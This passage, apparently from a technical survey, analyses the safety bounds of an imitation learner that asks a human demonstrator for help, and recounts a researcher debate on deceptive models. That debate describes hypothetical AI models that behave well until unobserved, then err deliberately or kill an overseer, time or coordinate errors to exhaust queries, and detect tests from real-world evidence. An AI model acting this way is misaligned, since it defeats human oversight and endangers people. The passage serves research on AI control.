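Cohen and colleagues don't calculate the size of their bounds. The figures below come from putting numbers into their formulas, and the arithmetic is worth checking before relying on them. One column is for the travel agency, with 17 possible actions, 531,441 models and α = 10⁻¹⁴, assuming all models start with equal weight. The other is for a much easier case with two actions, w = 1/2 and α = 0.1.

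| | Travel agency | Two actions |
|---|---|---|
| s | 2.2 × 10⁵⁰ | 120,000 |
| Largest possible chance that the true model ever leaves the top set | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.2 |
| Steps before the limit on asking excludes anything | 2.2 × 10⁵⁰ | 120,000 |
| Length of run for the fifth theorem | 32,768 steps | 100 steps |
| How rare an event must be for that theorem to give a bound below 1 | 10^(−2.7 × 10¹⁹) | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁶² |

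The limit on the sum of θ³ over t steps excludes nothing until t exceeds it, because θ³ can't exceed 1. At a billion steps a second, the travel agency would have to run for about 7 × 10³³ years before the theorem ruled out asking at every step. In the simulation, the imitator asked only about 487 times. Even in the easy case, the theorem guarantees an average query rate of 10% or less only after 120 million steps. If the two models in that case were "always left" and "always right", a single query would identify the correct one.

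The fifth theorem is even further from practical use. In the two-action case, it allows an event with a probability of one in a billion billion under the demonstrator to be certain under the imitator. The bound falls to 10% only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is below about 10⁻⁹⁹⁵. The theorem also excludes runs in which the true model drops out of the top set, so a bound on the event's total probability must add α/w, which is 0.2 here.

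A cruder argument gives much tighter bounds over these lengths. Since θ is at most 1, each step can at most double the probability of a particular course of events, so over t steps an event's probability rises by a factor of at most 2ᵗ. After 100 steps, this gives a bound below 1 for any event with probability below 8 × 10⁻³¹. The fifth theorem gives a tighter bound than this only once t exceeds about 3s, which is 360,000 steps in the easy case. The fourth theorem is also weaker than the doubling argument after 100 steps, when it bounds the divergence at about 1,660 and doubling alone limits it to about 87.

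Most of the looseness comes from α. It must be smaller than w, so s grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴. The known error bounds for a Bayesian average grow only with log(1/w), which is about 13 for the travel agency, and those for following the single most probable model grow with 1/w. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α "unfortunate". The only proof they found was roundabout, and they don't know whether the result can be improved.

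The simulation suggests that it can, at least for problems like this one. Making α ten times smaller multiplies s by a thousand but, by the rough calculation in the previous section, adds only about 30 queries across the three clients.

### A much stronger guarantee for single actions

The second theorem's bound is already strong at realistic sizes, and it doesn't depend on t. If the demonstrator would never take some action in a situation, the true model gives that action a probability of 0, so the minimum over the top set is 0 as long as the true model is in it. The demonstrator also won't choose the action if asked. For the travel agency, the chance that the imitator ever sends a client who always wants a Michelin star to a restaurant without one is therefore at most 5 × 10⁻⁹.

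The factor 1 + θ gives a similar result for actions that the demonstrator takes only rarely. It is not among the five theorems, but it takes one line to derive. Suppose that in every situation the demonstrator's chance of a disastrous action is at most ε. The imitator's chance at each step is then at most (1 + θ) × ε, and adding up over t steps gives

chance of disaster ≤ (t + expected number of queries) × ε + α/w.

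The imitator can't make more than t queries in t steps, so this is at most 2tε + α/w. The same reasoning gives tε for the demonstrator acting alone. The travel agency needed 487 queries in its 32,768 steps, which makes the first term only 1.5% larger than tε.

The fifth theorem looks much worse because it covers a harder problem. It requires only that the event be unlikely over the demonstrator's whole run, and an event can be unlikely because she is hardly ever in a situation where it could happen. Suppose a driver avoids an icy bridge on all but one trip in a million, but skids half the time when she crosses it. Her overall chance of skidding is tiny, yet ε is 0.5 on the bridge. If the imitator reaches the bridge more often than she does, it can skid more often overall even if it copies her well there. This is distribution shift again, and the single-action guarantee avoids it only by assuming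 that the demonstrator is safe in every situation the imitator might reach.

These loose theorems still have some value because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, earlier work gave little reason to think that an imitator could exist at all without restarts. The theorems also don't assume an upper limit on how bad an outcome can be. DAgger's guarantees assume that the loss at each step is bounded, and expected loss then rises about as much when a risk goes from 1% to 2% as when it goes from one in a billion to 1%. Cohen and colleagues think the second rise is far more worrying, because people tend to keep the risk of truly devastating events well below 1%, and a demonstrator may have an extremely good reason for never doing something.

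### Is the true demonstrator on the list?

All five theorems assume realizability. Cohen and colleagues admit that this assumption is often unrealistic, because a computational model of a demonstrator will never match the real demonstrator exactly.

The travel agency example shows what can go wrong when no model on the list is correct. Every model gives a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1 that a client wants vegetarian options. Suppose one client wants them half the time. The first "no" eliminates the value 1. After that, each "yes" cancels a "no", so the balance between 2/3 and 1/3 wanders at random. On average, it takes about 2,200 of the demonstrator's choices for the weight of one of the two to fall below 10⁻¹⁴ by chance and drop out of the top set. If the client's other preferences are settled by then, the remaining top models all agree and the imitator stops asking about this client. The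 weights change only when the demonstrator chooses, so the imitator never corrects its error.

The harm here is small, because 2/3 is not far from 1/2. Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that if the best approximation on the list rarely causes a certain bad event, then the imitator will rarely cause it too, but they leave the proof to others. One difficulty is that the evidence selects the model that best predicts the demonstrator's ordinary choices, which may not be the one that is right about a rare dangerous choice. If every model on the list is wrong about the failed lights at the level crossing, the minimum rule offers no protection.

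A longer list makes the first premise, that the true demonstrator is on the list, more plausible. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* points out that the imitator avoids one common obstacle to realizability. A system that models the whole world would have to contain a model of itself, but the imitator has to model only the demonstrator, and it can be bigger than she is. But a longer list also spreads the prior weight over more models, which weakens the bounds. For the 1,000-bit program in the previous section, s is above 10¹²⁰⁴.

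### Setting α without knowing w

The second theorem provides no guarantee unless α is smaller than w. Suppose a builder estimates w at one in a million and, to be careful, sets α a thousand times lower, at one in a billion. If w is actually one in a billion too, then α/w = 1 and the guarantee no longer holds, but the builder would see no sign of this.

Cohen and colleagues suggest raising w before relying on the theorems. The demonstrator chooses every action for the first N steps, and the builder then treats the posterior weights as a new prior. If each choice halved the weight of the wrong models relative to the true one, 19 choices would raise w from 1/531,441 to about 1/2. If the builder accepts a 1% chance of losing the true model and sets α accordingly, this pre-training would cut s from about 3 × 10³¹ to 8 × 10⁹. The limit on asking would still allow the imitator to ask at every one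 of the first eight billion steps.

Pre-training works only if the wrong models make mistakes during it. Cohen and colleagues describe a bad case in which each wrong model disagrees with the true one at just one step, so the demonstrator eliminates them one at a time. The level crossing is similar because ordinary journeys give no evidence against the model that drives on when the lights are out. A thousand models with such exceptions could together have as much weight as the true model.

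In the forum discussion, Cohen argued that this is not the normal situation. He expected at least half of the models with more weight than the true one to fail to predict a single ordinary paragraph of text, so the true model's share would at first grow very quickly. Paul Christiano accepted that this might last "for a while", but replied that if safety depends on it, somebody should turn it into a theorem. Cohen agreed, but said it might be hard to state formally without simply assuming it.

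### Does it matter who chose the action?

The fourth and fifth theorems also require *fairness*, meaning that the same action has the same effect whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. The other three don't need this, because a model on the list can take into account who acted before.

The fairness assumption fails if the agency's clients leave when they learn that a machine picks their restaurants, even if its recommendations are perfect. Cohen and colleagues answer that if the environment treats identical actions differently depending on who takes them, it's unclear what imitation accomplishes. This is a reasonable defence of the theorem, but the theorem guarantees nothing to a builder whose clients object to machines. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy noted in the forum discussion that a user taking an action and an AI taking the same action are never physically identical events.

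The demonstrator must also be fair, meaning that her choices must not depend on who made the earlier ones. Human demonstrators are unlikely to meet this condition. For example, the human who exaggerated commands to Kobayashi's four-legged robot would have had no reason to do so if the imitator had never been in control.

### Only as safe as the demonstrator

Even if every premise holds, the imitator is safe only relative to its demonstrator. If she would crash on one trip in 10,000, the theorems give no reason to expect fewer crashes from the imitator. They apply equally to her skill and her bad habits, because correcting her mistakes would make the imitation less accurate.

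Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask only that people trust the demonstrator to avoid the particular outcomes that worry them, not that she be reliable in every respect. A demonstrator who picks mediocre restaurants but never spends the client's money without permission would be good enough for a builder who cares only about the money.

Convergence can also be of little use if the demonstrator changes. Koen Holtman, another participant in the forum discussion, considered a run in which the true model has dropped out of the top set and the imitator then takes an action that kills the demonstrator. Later queries get no response, which the system records as a choice to do nothing, so the imitator eventually learns to do nothing too. A theorem about limits would still hold in this case, because the imitator does converge to its demonstrator after the disaster.

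Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject six published arguments that a sufficiently advanced system trained to imitate humans would threaten humanity with extinction. Their claim is only about extinction, so it could be true even if an imitator causes accidents as often as people do.

### Attempts to tighten the bounds

When Cohen and colleagues announced the imitator, they wrote that their bounds could probably be much tighter and asked for help. A simple case shows how much tighter they might be. Suppose 1,000 models have equal weight and make definite predictions, and each of the 999 wrong ones disagrees with the demonstrator at a single, different step. If all of them are in the top set, the imitator has to query the demonstrator 999 times. The number of queries can therefore be about 1/w in the worst case, while s is at least 48/w⁴ for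 two actions, or about 5 × 10¹³ here. Christiano described a harsher version of this case in the discussion. Cohen agreed that the dependence on w could be no better than 1/w and said that his proven bound was worse.

Kosoy sketched a way around this for two possible actions and a demonstrator who never acts at random. It requires knowing a lower limit δ on the true model's prior weight and an upper limit ε on the combined prior weight of all harmful models. The imitator discards every model with prior weight below δ and every model that has made a wrong prediction. It then compares the total prior weight of the remaining models that predict each action. If one total exceeds the other by more than ε, the harmful models can't have decided the outcome, so the imitator takes the action with the larger total. It also acts if all the remaining models predict the same action, and otherwise it asks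 the demonstrator.

Early on, the imitator queries only when the two sides are nearly balanced, so each answer eliminates about half the remaining weight. Once the remaining weight falls to about ε, each query still eliminates at least one model of weight δ or more. The total is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ queries, which is about 1,000 when δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻³. The simple case above would need a million at the same w.

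Christiano agreed that this settled the number of queries for such demonstrators. For demonstrators who act partly at random, he expected the number to be closer to ε²/δ², which would be a million in this example. Cohen was less sure that the argument would carry over, because probabilities can shrink to zero and still have an infinite sum. The sketch also assumes that any prediction is safe if the harmful models had no influence on it. Kosoy said she would like a formal justification for that assumption.

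Kosoy also hoped to drop the realizability assumption by using *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory she was developing that allows a hypothesis to describe only part of reality. At the time of the discussion, she had only a rough idea of how this would work for imitation.

The 2024 paper by Cohen and colleagues uses the bounds in a way that avoids s, though it doesn't tighten them. As the previous section explained, keeping a reward-seeking system close to a Bayesian average doesn't reliably keep it close to the demonstrator. At the level crossing, a system that copies the average has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the demonstrator.

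While the true model is in the top set, the imitator that asks for help gives each action an unaided probability no higher than the demonstrator's. A system that stays within a given divergence of those probabilities is therefore at least as close to the demonstrator. The chance that this guarantee fails is α/w, however long the run. But the unaided probabilities may be so low that no action stays within the divergence limit, and the system must then ask for help. To show that this need will fade, the paper cites the original bound on the sum of cubes, which has all the weaknesses described above.

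## Whether deceptive models can exhaust the demonstrator

In the worst case from the previous section, each wrong model disagrees with the demonstrator at a single, different step, so the imitator has to query the demonstrator at every one of those steps. Ordinary errors would rarely follow this pattern, but models that could choose when to err could produce it deliberately. In the discussion below *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Michael Cohen and other alignment researchers debated in 2021 how many queries this could require.

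### Models with aims of their own

Training selects models that predict well, regardless of why they do. It could select a program that reproduces the demonstrator's habits, or one that plans towards an unrelated goal and predicts accurately only because an early mistake would get it discarded. The second program would make a deliberate error as soon as doing so served its goal. The *inner alignment problem* is the risk that training selects a *deceptive model* of this kind.

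Koen Holtman gave an example in which every wrong model plans for a different goal. A human stands by with a hammer and will smash the machine if it does anything unexpected, so the best plan for every goal is to act as the demonstrator would. One day the human is distracted, and the best plan for every goal becomes killing the human. Until that day, the models' predictions match an honest model's.

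The minimum rule handles a single deceptive model the same way it handled the model that drives on at the level crossing. On the critical day, the deceptive model and the true model predict different actions, so the imitator asks the demonstrator, whose answer eliminates the deceptive model. This works even if the deceptive model has 90% of the posterior weight and the true model has 10%. An imitator that averaged the two would take the harmful action with probability 0.9.

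A deceptive model leads to one query, however much weight it has, as long as α is small enough to keep the true model in the top set. Holtman gave a case where α is too large, with ten billion equally weighted models and α = 10⁻⁴. The top set then holds only 10,000 models, so the chance that it includes the true one is one in a million. If the other models all err on the same day, the imitator finds no disagreement and acts without asking. With α below 10⁻¹⁰, the top set holds all ten billion models, and the imitator asks the demonstrator. Holtman agreed that the method works in that case.

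Asking the demonstrator protects only against harmful outputs. Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that a model might also do harm through the physical side effects of running it on a computer. The best remedy she knew of was homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it.

### Ten models and ten critical decisions

Paul Christiano asked what happens when there are many deceptive models. Suppose there are N models of equal weight, one of them true, and N decisions at which a wrong action would be catastrophic. At each decision, one model differs from all the others. That model is deceptive at all but one decision, where it is the true model and all the deceptive models predict the same catastrophic action. The imitator can't tell in advance which decision that is.

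With N = 10, following the majority would be right nine times and catastrophic once, so the imitator has to ask whenever any model disagrees with the others. Suppose the dangerous decision is the seventh. The first six queries eliminate one deceptive model each. At the seventh, the three remaining deceptive models all disagree with the true model, and the demonstrator's answer eliminates them. The imitator needs no more queries after that. If the dangerous decision is equally likely to come at any point, the imitator makes 5.4 queries on average and nine at most.

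With 1,000 models, the average is about 500. As in the simpler case from the previous section, this average grows in proportion to 1/w, where w is the true model's prior weight. Christiano thought w was probably below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴.

Cohen answered that this was the wrong number to look at. He expected ordinary observations to eliminate most wrong models early. That would leave the true model and the competent deceptive ones, so the number of queries would depend on the ratio of their weights. Christiano replied that competent deceptive models would hardly ever make an early mistake, so the period of rapid progress must end if any such models exist.

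### What a hundred bits would cost

If the models are programs and each extra bit of length halves the prior weight, a small difference in length makes an enormous difference in weight. Christiano considered models a trillion bits long and wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if the intended model took 100 bits more to specify than an effective deceptive one. Those 100 bits are one part in ten billion of the program's length, but they give the deceptive model 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. If the number of queries grew in proportion to this ratio, a demonstrator who answered a billion queries a second would need 40 trillion years to answer them all.

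Cohen objected that a single model with 2¹⁰⁰ times the true model's weight still uses up only one query. Christiano answered that if one deceptive model is 100 bits shorter than the true one, there must be around 2¹⁰⁰ deceptive models shorter than the true one, because the spare length can be filled with arbitrary bits. Cohen accepted this.

The extra bits would do harm only if they changed the model's behaviour, for example by setting when it errs, because copies that behave identically all fail at the same query. A hundred bits can specify 2¹⁰⁰ different moments, far more than any imitator will run for, so in practice deceptive models could keep appearing indefinitely.

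Cohen guessed that deceptive models are longer than honest ones. A deceptive model has to work out what the demonstrator would do and also decide when to depart from it, so he expected the part that predicts the demonstrator to be simpler on its own. Christiano replied that a program can be shorter than one of its parts if it generates that part. A direct simulation of a human might take many bits, but a short program could compute that simulation and then run it.

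Rohin Shah's example of a deceptive model shows how this might happen. A short program could specify simple laws of physics and run them until an alien civilisation evolves. The aliens realise that they are in a simulation, predict well so that training selects their program, and eventually make mistakes on purpose. Their world might take fewer bits to specify than one human demonstrator.

*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, a forum post from May 2021, rejects the claim that a deceptive model must be more complex than an honest one, calling it "exactly wrong". Its author had heard the claim in a conversation and replied that nobody knows how to prove it, and that there would be no inner alignment problem if somebody did. Christiano made a similar point to Cohen, telling him that if the simplest accurate model were always honest, a builder could use that model and wouldn't need an imitator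 that defers. Cohen said that he expected this to be true and worked on inner alignment in case it wasn't.

### Would the errors come at different times?

Cohen also doubted that deceptive models would spread out their errors. Some moments are much better for an attack than others, so many models should err at the same moments, and a single query would then eliminate them all. Spreading out the errors would wear down the demonstrator with queries, but a model that errs when few others do gives up its own chance to attack and helps only the models that err later.

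Christiano answered that a popular moment is a bad choice for a deceptive model if the imitator is almost certain to ask the demonstrator then. If the chance of discovery is 99.99% on the best day and small on a slightly worse day, a competent deceptive model would choose the slightly worse day.

He also argued from a limit on queries, using billions of models, but a smaller example shows the same thing. Suppose the demonstrator will answer five queries and there are ten deceptive models. The imitator can query at no more than five of the ten best moments for an attack, so the chance of a query is at most half for at least one of them. A model that errs at that moment can expect to do at least half the harm possible then.

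Cohen replied that the imitator doesn't allocate its queries in advance. It queries the demonstrator because models disagree, so a deliberate error always triggers a query as long as the true model is in the top set. The deceptive models could succeed only if the operators lost patience after a billion queries and raised α. Each deceptive model would do better to wait while others triggered those queries, and if they all waited, the imitator would keep behaving well.

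Evan Hubinger asked why deceptive models wouldn't coordinate. Cohen answered that they can't influence each other, and that any model could benefit from the others' sacrifice without making one itself. Another participant suggested that a deceptive model might prefer *any* deceptive model's success to a 0.1% chance of its own. Cohen thought this possible but uncommon, because a world arranged for another random goal would usually have very little value under the model's own goal.

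The two positions partly answer different questions. If someone answers every query indefinitely, no deliberate error succeeds. Cohen said that he cared about the long-run share of steps with a query, not the total number, and a company with permanent staff might accept one query in every thousand steps. But if the builder plans to stop answering after a fixed number of queries, Christiano's argument applies, and the protection lasts only until that number is reached.

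### Kosoy's thresholds

In Kosoy's sketch from the previous section, the imitator doesn't have to query the demonstrator enough to rule out every wrong model. The true model has weight at least δ, the deceptive models together have weight at most ε, and the imitator can act without asking if the models on one side outweigh those on the other by more than ε.

With ε = 0.05, for example, the imitator goes left if left has a weight of 0.40 and right has 0.30. Even if all the deceptive models were on the left, left would still lead by 0.35 to 0.30 without them. If the weights are 0.33 for left and 0.30 for right, the deceptive models could have decided the outcome, so the imitator asks the demonstrator.

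To count the queries, let M be the total weight of the remaining models. The imitator asks only when the two sides are within ε of each other, so the side that turns out to be right weighs at most (M + ε)/2. Each query therefore at least halves the amount by which M exceeds ε. M starts at no more than 1, so after k queries it is at most ε + 1/2ᵏ.

With the previous section's values of ε = 10⁻³ and δ = 10⁻⁶, M is at most about 0.001001 after 20 queries. That leaves at most about 1,000 models, and every further query eliminates at least one, so the total number of queries is at most about 1,020.

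The sketch saves no queries in Christiano's case with ten models. There δ is 0.1 and ε is 0.9, so a majority of nine models to one leads by only 0.8, and the imitator still has to query the demonstrator. The sketch does save queries when most of the wrong models are mistaken rather than deceptive. If those mistaken models have a large enough lead, the imitator takes their action without querying, and never learns that the demonstrator would have acted differently.

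Kosoy assumes that such honest mistakes are safe, though she noted earlier in the discussion that a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each comes from a different harmless model. For example, one model might turn on the gas to cook, and another, which never cooks, might then leave the kitchen.

Christiano thought there was a significant probability that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more. One reason is that a model of the physical world also needs bits to specify where the demonstrator's actions are in that world. Simulated aliens who want to influence a prediction would consider only the moments worth attacking, which could save many of those bits.

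Kosoy proposed a prior that would make this step easy for every model by passing each simple program's output through a large, randomly chosen machine. Christiano had considered a similar idea but feared that any remaining flaw in a prior would give deceptive models an advantage. Kosoy expected most flaws to affect the true model and the deceptive ones about equally, which would leave the ratio unchanged.

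The sketch also assumes that asking is always safe. Christiano questioned this too, because many systems might stop to ask at the same moment, like the robots in the dark warehouse described in the section on handovers. Kosoy suggested starting with a single AI project, which would research how to organise the rest.

### One network instead of a list

Hubinger first objected that Cohen had assumed the whole problem away. He thought the post assumed that the trained model is a perfect Bayesian reasoner, whereas developers train a neural network and can only hope it turns out as they intended.

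Shah replied that the Bayesian part stands for the training process, which selects among models of the demonstrator. Some of those models may be deceptive, so the problem still has to be solved. Hubinger agreed that he had misread the setup, withdrew the objection and said he was much more excited about the research.

Hubinger kept a narrower objection: he saw no easy way to get the whole top set of models from gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts one network to reduce its errors, and he compared the result to the single most probable model. Training several networks might not help, because networks from the same training process behave very similarly, and he cited evidence that they become more alike as they get larger.

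Vlad Mikulik raised the same worry about ensembles. The minimum rule needs only one honest model in the top set, but an ensemble whose members share a flaw might contain none. Suppose each of five networks has a 20% chance of being deceptive. If the chances are independent, the probability that all five are deceptive is 0.03%. If the networks always turn out alike, it is 20%, the same as for a single network. Mikulik thought an ensemble would still be safer than a single network. Cohen agreed that the ensemble's errors might be correlated, and said he claimed a solution only for ideal Bayesian reasoning.

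Cohen also doubted that a capable learner could depend on such a narrow search, because people consider several explanations when they do science, or even when they ask someone to clarify a sentence. Hubinger answered that the training process doesn't need this ability to produce a model that has it, just as evolution produced intelligent predictors though it is not one itself.

### Kosoy's proposals for neural networks

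Kosoy saw no sharp line between gradient descent and Bayesian reasoning, since any effective learning method must approximate the latter to some degree. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, she suggests several ways to find out whether a network's prediction has plausible rivals:

- Train a population of networks from random starting points, with noise added during training, and check whether they agree.
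- Estimate confidence from the Gaussian process that corresponds to an extremely wide network.
- For each prediction, train a second network to make the opposite prediction. If it learns about as quickly as the original, or needs weights of similar size, the data don't settle the question.
- Train a network on many artificial worlds to predict only when it can do so safely.

For the last of these, she proposed a reward of 0 for asking and

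1 − (1 − c) × the largest value of (p + d) / (q + d)

for predicting. Here p is the predicted probability of an outcome, q is its true probability, and c and d are small constants. With c = 0.1, a perfect prediction earns 0.1, and a prediction earns more than asking only if no ratio exceeds 1/0.9, or about 1.11. If the demonstrator goes right 10% of the time and the network predicts 20%, then with d = 0.01 the ratio is 0.21/0.11 = 1.91 and the reward is −0.72. The network should have asked. Like the minimum rule, this reward discourages giving any action much more probability than the demonstrator does.

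Hubinger objected that nothing guarantees that a network trained on a reward will pursue it, which is the inner alignment problem again. Kosoy answered that the builder could compare the network's score with the best possible one. She added that a deceptive network in an artificial world would have no information about the real world with which to decide when to err. She estimated that running the network in n such worlds, each for as long as the planned deployment, would reduce the chance of failure to the order of 1/n. Showing with 95% confidence that this chance is at most one in a million would take about three million full-length runs without a failure, which Kosoy conceded was impractical.

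Hubinger didn't think the network would stay ignorant for long. A useful system reads text from the internet, which could reveal the year, or whether anyone has factored a certain very large number. A network could behave perfectly in every test and err only after seeing such evidence. Kosoy said that her training used no real text, and Hubinger replied that a network trained this way couldn't do much in the world. They eventually agreed that the proposal depends on realizability, meaning that the real world must be a typical draw from the artificial worlds. Hubinger seriously questioned whether that assumption could hold in practice.

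The section on EnsembleDAgger described physics models that made correlated but unintentional errors, with predictions that were all too low outside their training range. Deliberate errors could be harder to detect, because networks that had learned the same goal would have the same reason to err at the same moment.

### Positions since the debate

Cohen still relied on the imitator in his 2024 paper with Bengio and others, but had no practical way to compute it. That paper therefore leaves open what could replace the posterior in a neural network.

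Kosoy moved on from plain imitation. Her 2023 overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, describes Physicalist Superimitation, a hypothetical method meant to learn the user's values and act on them. She has also kept working on the theory that she hoped would remove the realizability assumption. Her list of recent work, as of April 2026, includes *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, which bounds a learner's losses when each of its models gives a set of possible probabilities instead of a single one.

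Hubinger's remaining objection depends on how gradient descent behaves, which is still poorly understood. In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) listed basic questions about it as open research problems. One is whether the randomness in ordinary training is essential for exploring different solutions or just a computational convenience. Kosoy's first proposal depends on the answer, because noise and random starting points can stand in for a posterior only if they lead to networks that really differ.

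## Guarantees under other assumptions

The Bayesian imitator learns in one unbroken run, and the proven limit on its queries is too high to be useful. Other researchers have proved lower limits, or different safety guarantees, by assuming more about the environment or the demonstrator.

### Restarts and a simulator

*Active Imitation Learning* (Judah, Fern and colleagues, 2014) assumes, as DAgger does, that episodes restart after T steps. It also assumes the imitator has a simulator, so the imitator can generate situations itself and ask the demonstrator to label only a few of them.

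Let e be the total reward the imitator may lose per episode compared with the demonstrator. (In DAgger's bounds, e was an error rate per step.) Leaving out constants, learning from recordings takes about T³/e labels, and in favourable cases their method takes about T log(T³/e). For T = 100 and e = 0.01, learning from recordings takes about 100 million labels and their method, in those cases, about 1,840.

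The imitator needs fewer labels because it chooses which situations to ask about. Suppose the demonstrator steers left whenever the car is to the right of some line, and right otherwise. Locating the line to within one part in 100 million takes about 100 million labels if the positions are random. If the imitator instead always asks about the middle of the interval where the line could still be, each label halves that interval, so 27 labels are enough.

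The imitator should ask about situations that the demonstrator would reach, but it can't find these without asking her to act. The method works in T rounds, one for each step of an episode. In the first round, it runs an arbitrary policy in the simulator and learns her actions in the situations that come up. Every policy starts from the same situations, so the new policy is nearly right about the first step. Running the new policy then leads to roughly the same situations at the second step as the demonstrator would reach, and so on. If each round leaves an error rate of a, the final imitator disagrees with the demonstrator somewhere in an episode with probability at most T²a, so it loses at most T³a.

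The logarithmic guarantee requires a deterministic demonstrator whose policy is among the candidates, and a set of candidates of limited complexity. The share of situations in which the remaining candidates disagree must also shrink quickly as labels come in. If it doesn't, the method can need T times as many labels as learning from recordings, or 10 billion in the example. Judah and colleagues left open whether any method could keep the large reduction in labels without this risk.

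They also compared their method with the best bound then known for learning from recordings. Foster and colleagues' later analysis of behaviour cloning removes about one factor of T, which would lower the 100 million to about a million.

The measured saving was much smaller. Judah, Fern and Dietterich (2012), in *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning*, tested a practical version on cart-pole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart that moves left or right. Each round, the algorithm asks the demonstrator about one situation. It picks the one with the highest disagreement among five policies multiplied by an estimate of how common the situation is. It balanced the pole as well as the demonstrator after 30 to 35 queries, while learning from complete runs took about 100.

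A version that ignored how often each situation occurs did badly, partly because it asked about situations where the pole had already fallen too far to save. An imitator using Chernova and Veloso's confidence-based requests also learned quickly, but it became confident too early, stopped asking and never reached full performance.

In all these tests, the demonstrator only labels situations from a simulator and never takes control, so the method provides no protection while the imitator learns.

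### A demonstrator who makes mistakes

*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) allows the demonstrator's answers to vary at random. The imitator tries to learn a policy that always takes the action she is most likely to choose, rather than to copy her actual behaviour. The difficulty of learning this policy depends on the *margin*, the probability of her most likely action minus that of her second most likely. The margin is 0.8 if she goes left 90% of the time and right 10%, and 0.1 if she goes left 55% of the time and right 45%.

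Recordings can be almost useless for this target. Sekhari and colleagues construct a task on which any method that learns only from recordings needs a number of runs that grows as 2ᵀ, even though the margin is always above 0.25. The reason seems to be that recordings contain hardly any examples of the late stages of a good run. A demonstrator who picks the right action with probability 0.75 at each step gets through 100 steps without a mistake in about three of every 10 trillion runs. An imitator that can ask avoids this problem by going to those stages itself and requesting labels there.

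With two actions, left and right, the imitator decides whether to query the demonstrator by first predicting a score, the probability of right minus the probability of left. It then calculates the largest difference between this prediction and the score from any model that still fits the earlier answers. If the predicted score is 0.5 and the largest difference is 0.3, every remaining model gives right the higher probability, so the imitator doesn't ask. If the predicted score is 0.2 and the largest difference is still 0.3, a remaining model might give left the higher probability, so it asks.

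Depending on the situation, this imitator may ask less or more often than the Bayesian imitator. When the top models give left a probability of 0.9 and 0.7, the Bayesian imitator sometimes asks, but this one doesn't because both models prefer left. At the parked van, where the demonstrator passes on either side equally often, the Bayesian imitator learns to pick a side at random. This imitator may keep asking there because the margin is zero.

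Suppose the margin is at least m in every situation that the demonstrator's preferred actions lead to, and that there are N candidate models for each step. Leaving out constants and some logarithms, the total number of queries over all episodes is at most

T² × D × log N / m².

For T = 100, the factor T²/m² is about 16,000 when m = 0.8 and a million when m = 0.1. Each low-margin situation on that path can raise the bound by as many as T queries.

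The margin has to be large only on the demonstrator's own path. Sekhari and colleagues give the example of human drivers, who know what to do in familiar traffic but may hesitate in an emergency. With a noisy demonstrator, DAgger's analysis would need the demonstrator to give clear answers in every situation the imitator might reach, including emergencies that a good driver would never cause.

D is the *eluder dimension*, the length of the longest sequence of situations in which a model can be nearly right about all the earlier ones and still be clearly wrong about the next. It is about d for linear functions of d numbers, but it can be as high as N − 1 for an arbitrary list of N models, as it is for the 1,000 models that each err at a different step. Sekhari and colleagues prove that no method can avoid such cases. For a million separate decisions, there is a set of 1,000 models on which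 any method that asks fewer than about 1,000 times can make on the order of 1,000 extra mistakes.

On cart-pole, their imitator made far fewer queries than DAgger but took longer to reach full performance. They also split the track into up to five zones, each with a demonstrator who was competent there and acted at random elsewhere. With these demonstrators, the imitator learned more per query than one that asked at every step.

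The experiments approximated the query rule because the exact version is tractable only for simple models such as linear functions. The imitator also carries out its own action before it decides whether to ask, which is too late to prevent harm.

### Catastrophe as a product

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop the assumption that the imitator can recover from any mistake. At each step, the imitator sees a situation and either acts or asks the demonstrator, whose action takes effect instead. The payoff of an action is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. The product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run.

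Most theoretical work on learning from a stream of decisions instead adds up losses, and the standard for success is only that the average loss per step goes to zero. A total loss of 1,000 over a million steps averages 0.001 per step, which looks good by that standard. But if every step carries a 0.001 chance of catastrophe, the chance of surviving a million steps is about 10⁻⁴³⁵.

Plaut and colleagues define regret as the demonstrator's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the imitator's, over the same situations. They want both this difference and the share of steps with a query to go to zero as runs get longer. The imitator never observes the payoffs, since it can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the demonstrator's answers.

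Regret is informative only if the demonstrator is safe. If she would almost certainly cause a catastrophe eventually, an imitator that does the same has hardly any regret. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no nearly safe demonstrator exists, it may be better not to deploy such a system.

### Why rare queries are not enough in general

Without further assumptions, the goal is impossible. Plaut and colleagues prove that if a method's query rate goes to zero, its worst-case regret goes to 1. In that case, the imitator almost certainly causes a catastrophe even if the demonstrator is perfectly safe.

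The proof divides a line of possible situations into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, with the danger greatest in the middle. A separate coin flip for each section decides which action is safe, so an answer in one section gives no information about the next.

Suppose a run has a million steps divided into 10,000 sections, and the imitator asks 1,000 times. At least 9,000 sections never get a query. The imitator can only guess in those sections, so it is wrong on about half of their 900,000 steps, or 450,000 times. If the danger in the middle of a section is 0.00005, each wrong guess adds a risk of 0.000025 on average. These risks add up to 11.25, so the imitator survives with probability about e^(−11.25), or one in 77,000.

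The number of sections must be between the number of queries and the number of steps. With fewer sections than queries, the imitator could query the demonstrator in every section. With a million sections, a wrong guess would reduce the probability of survival by at most 0.0000005, because danger has less time to build up in a shorter section, and the imitator would survive with a probability of at least 61%.

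### Carrying knowledge between similar situations

The danger builds up gradually in this example because Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization* throughout. Copying the action that the demonstrator chose in a similar situation must be almost as safe as asking her now. Formally, there is a number L such that the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most

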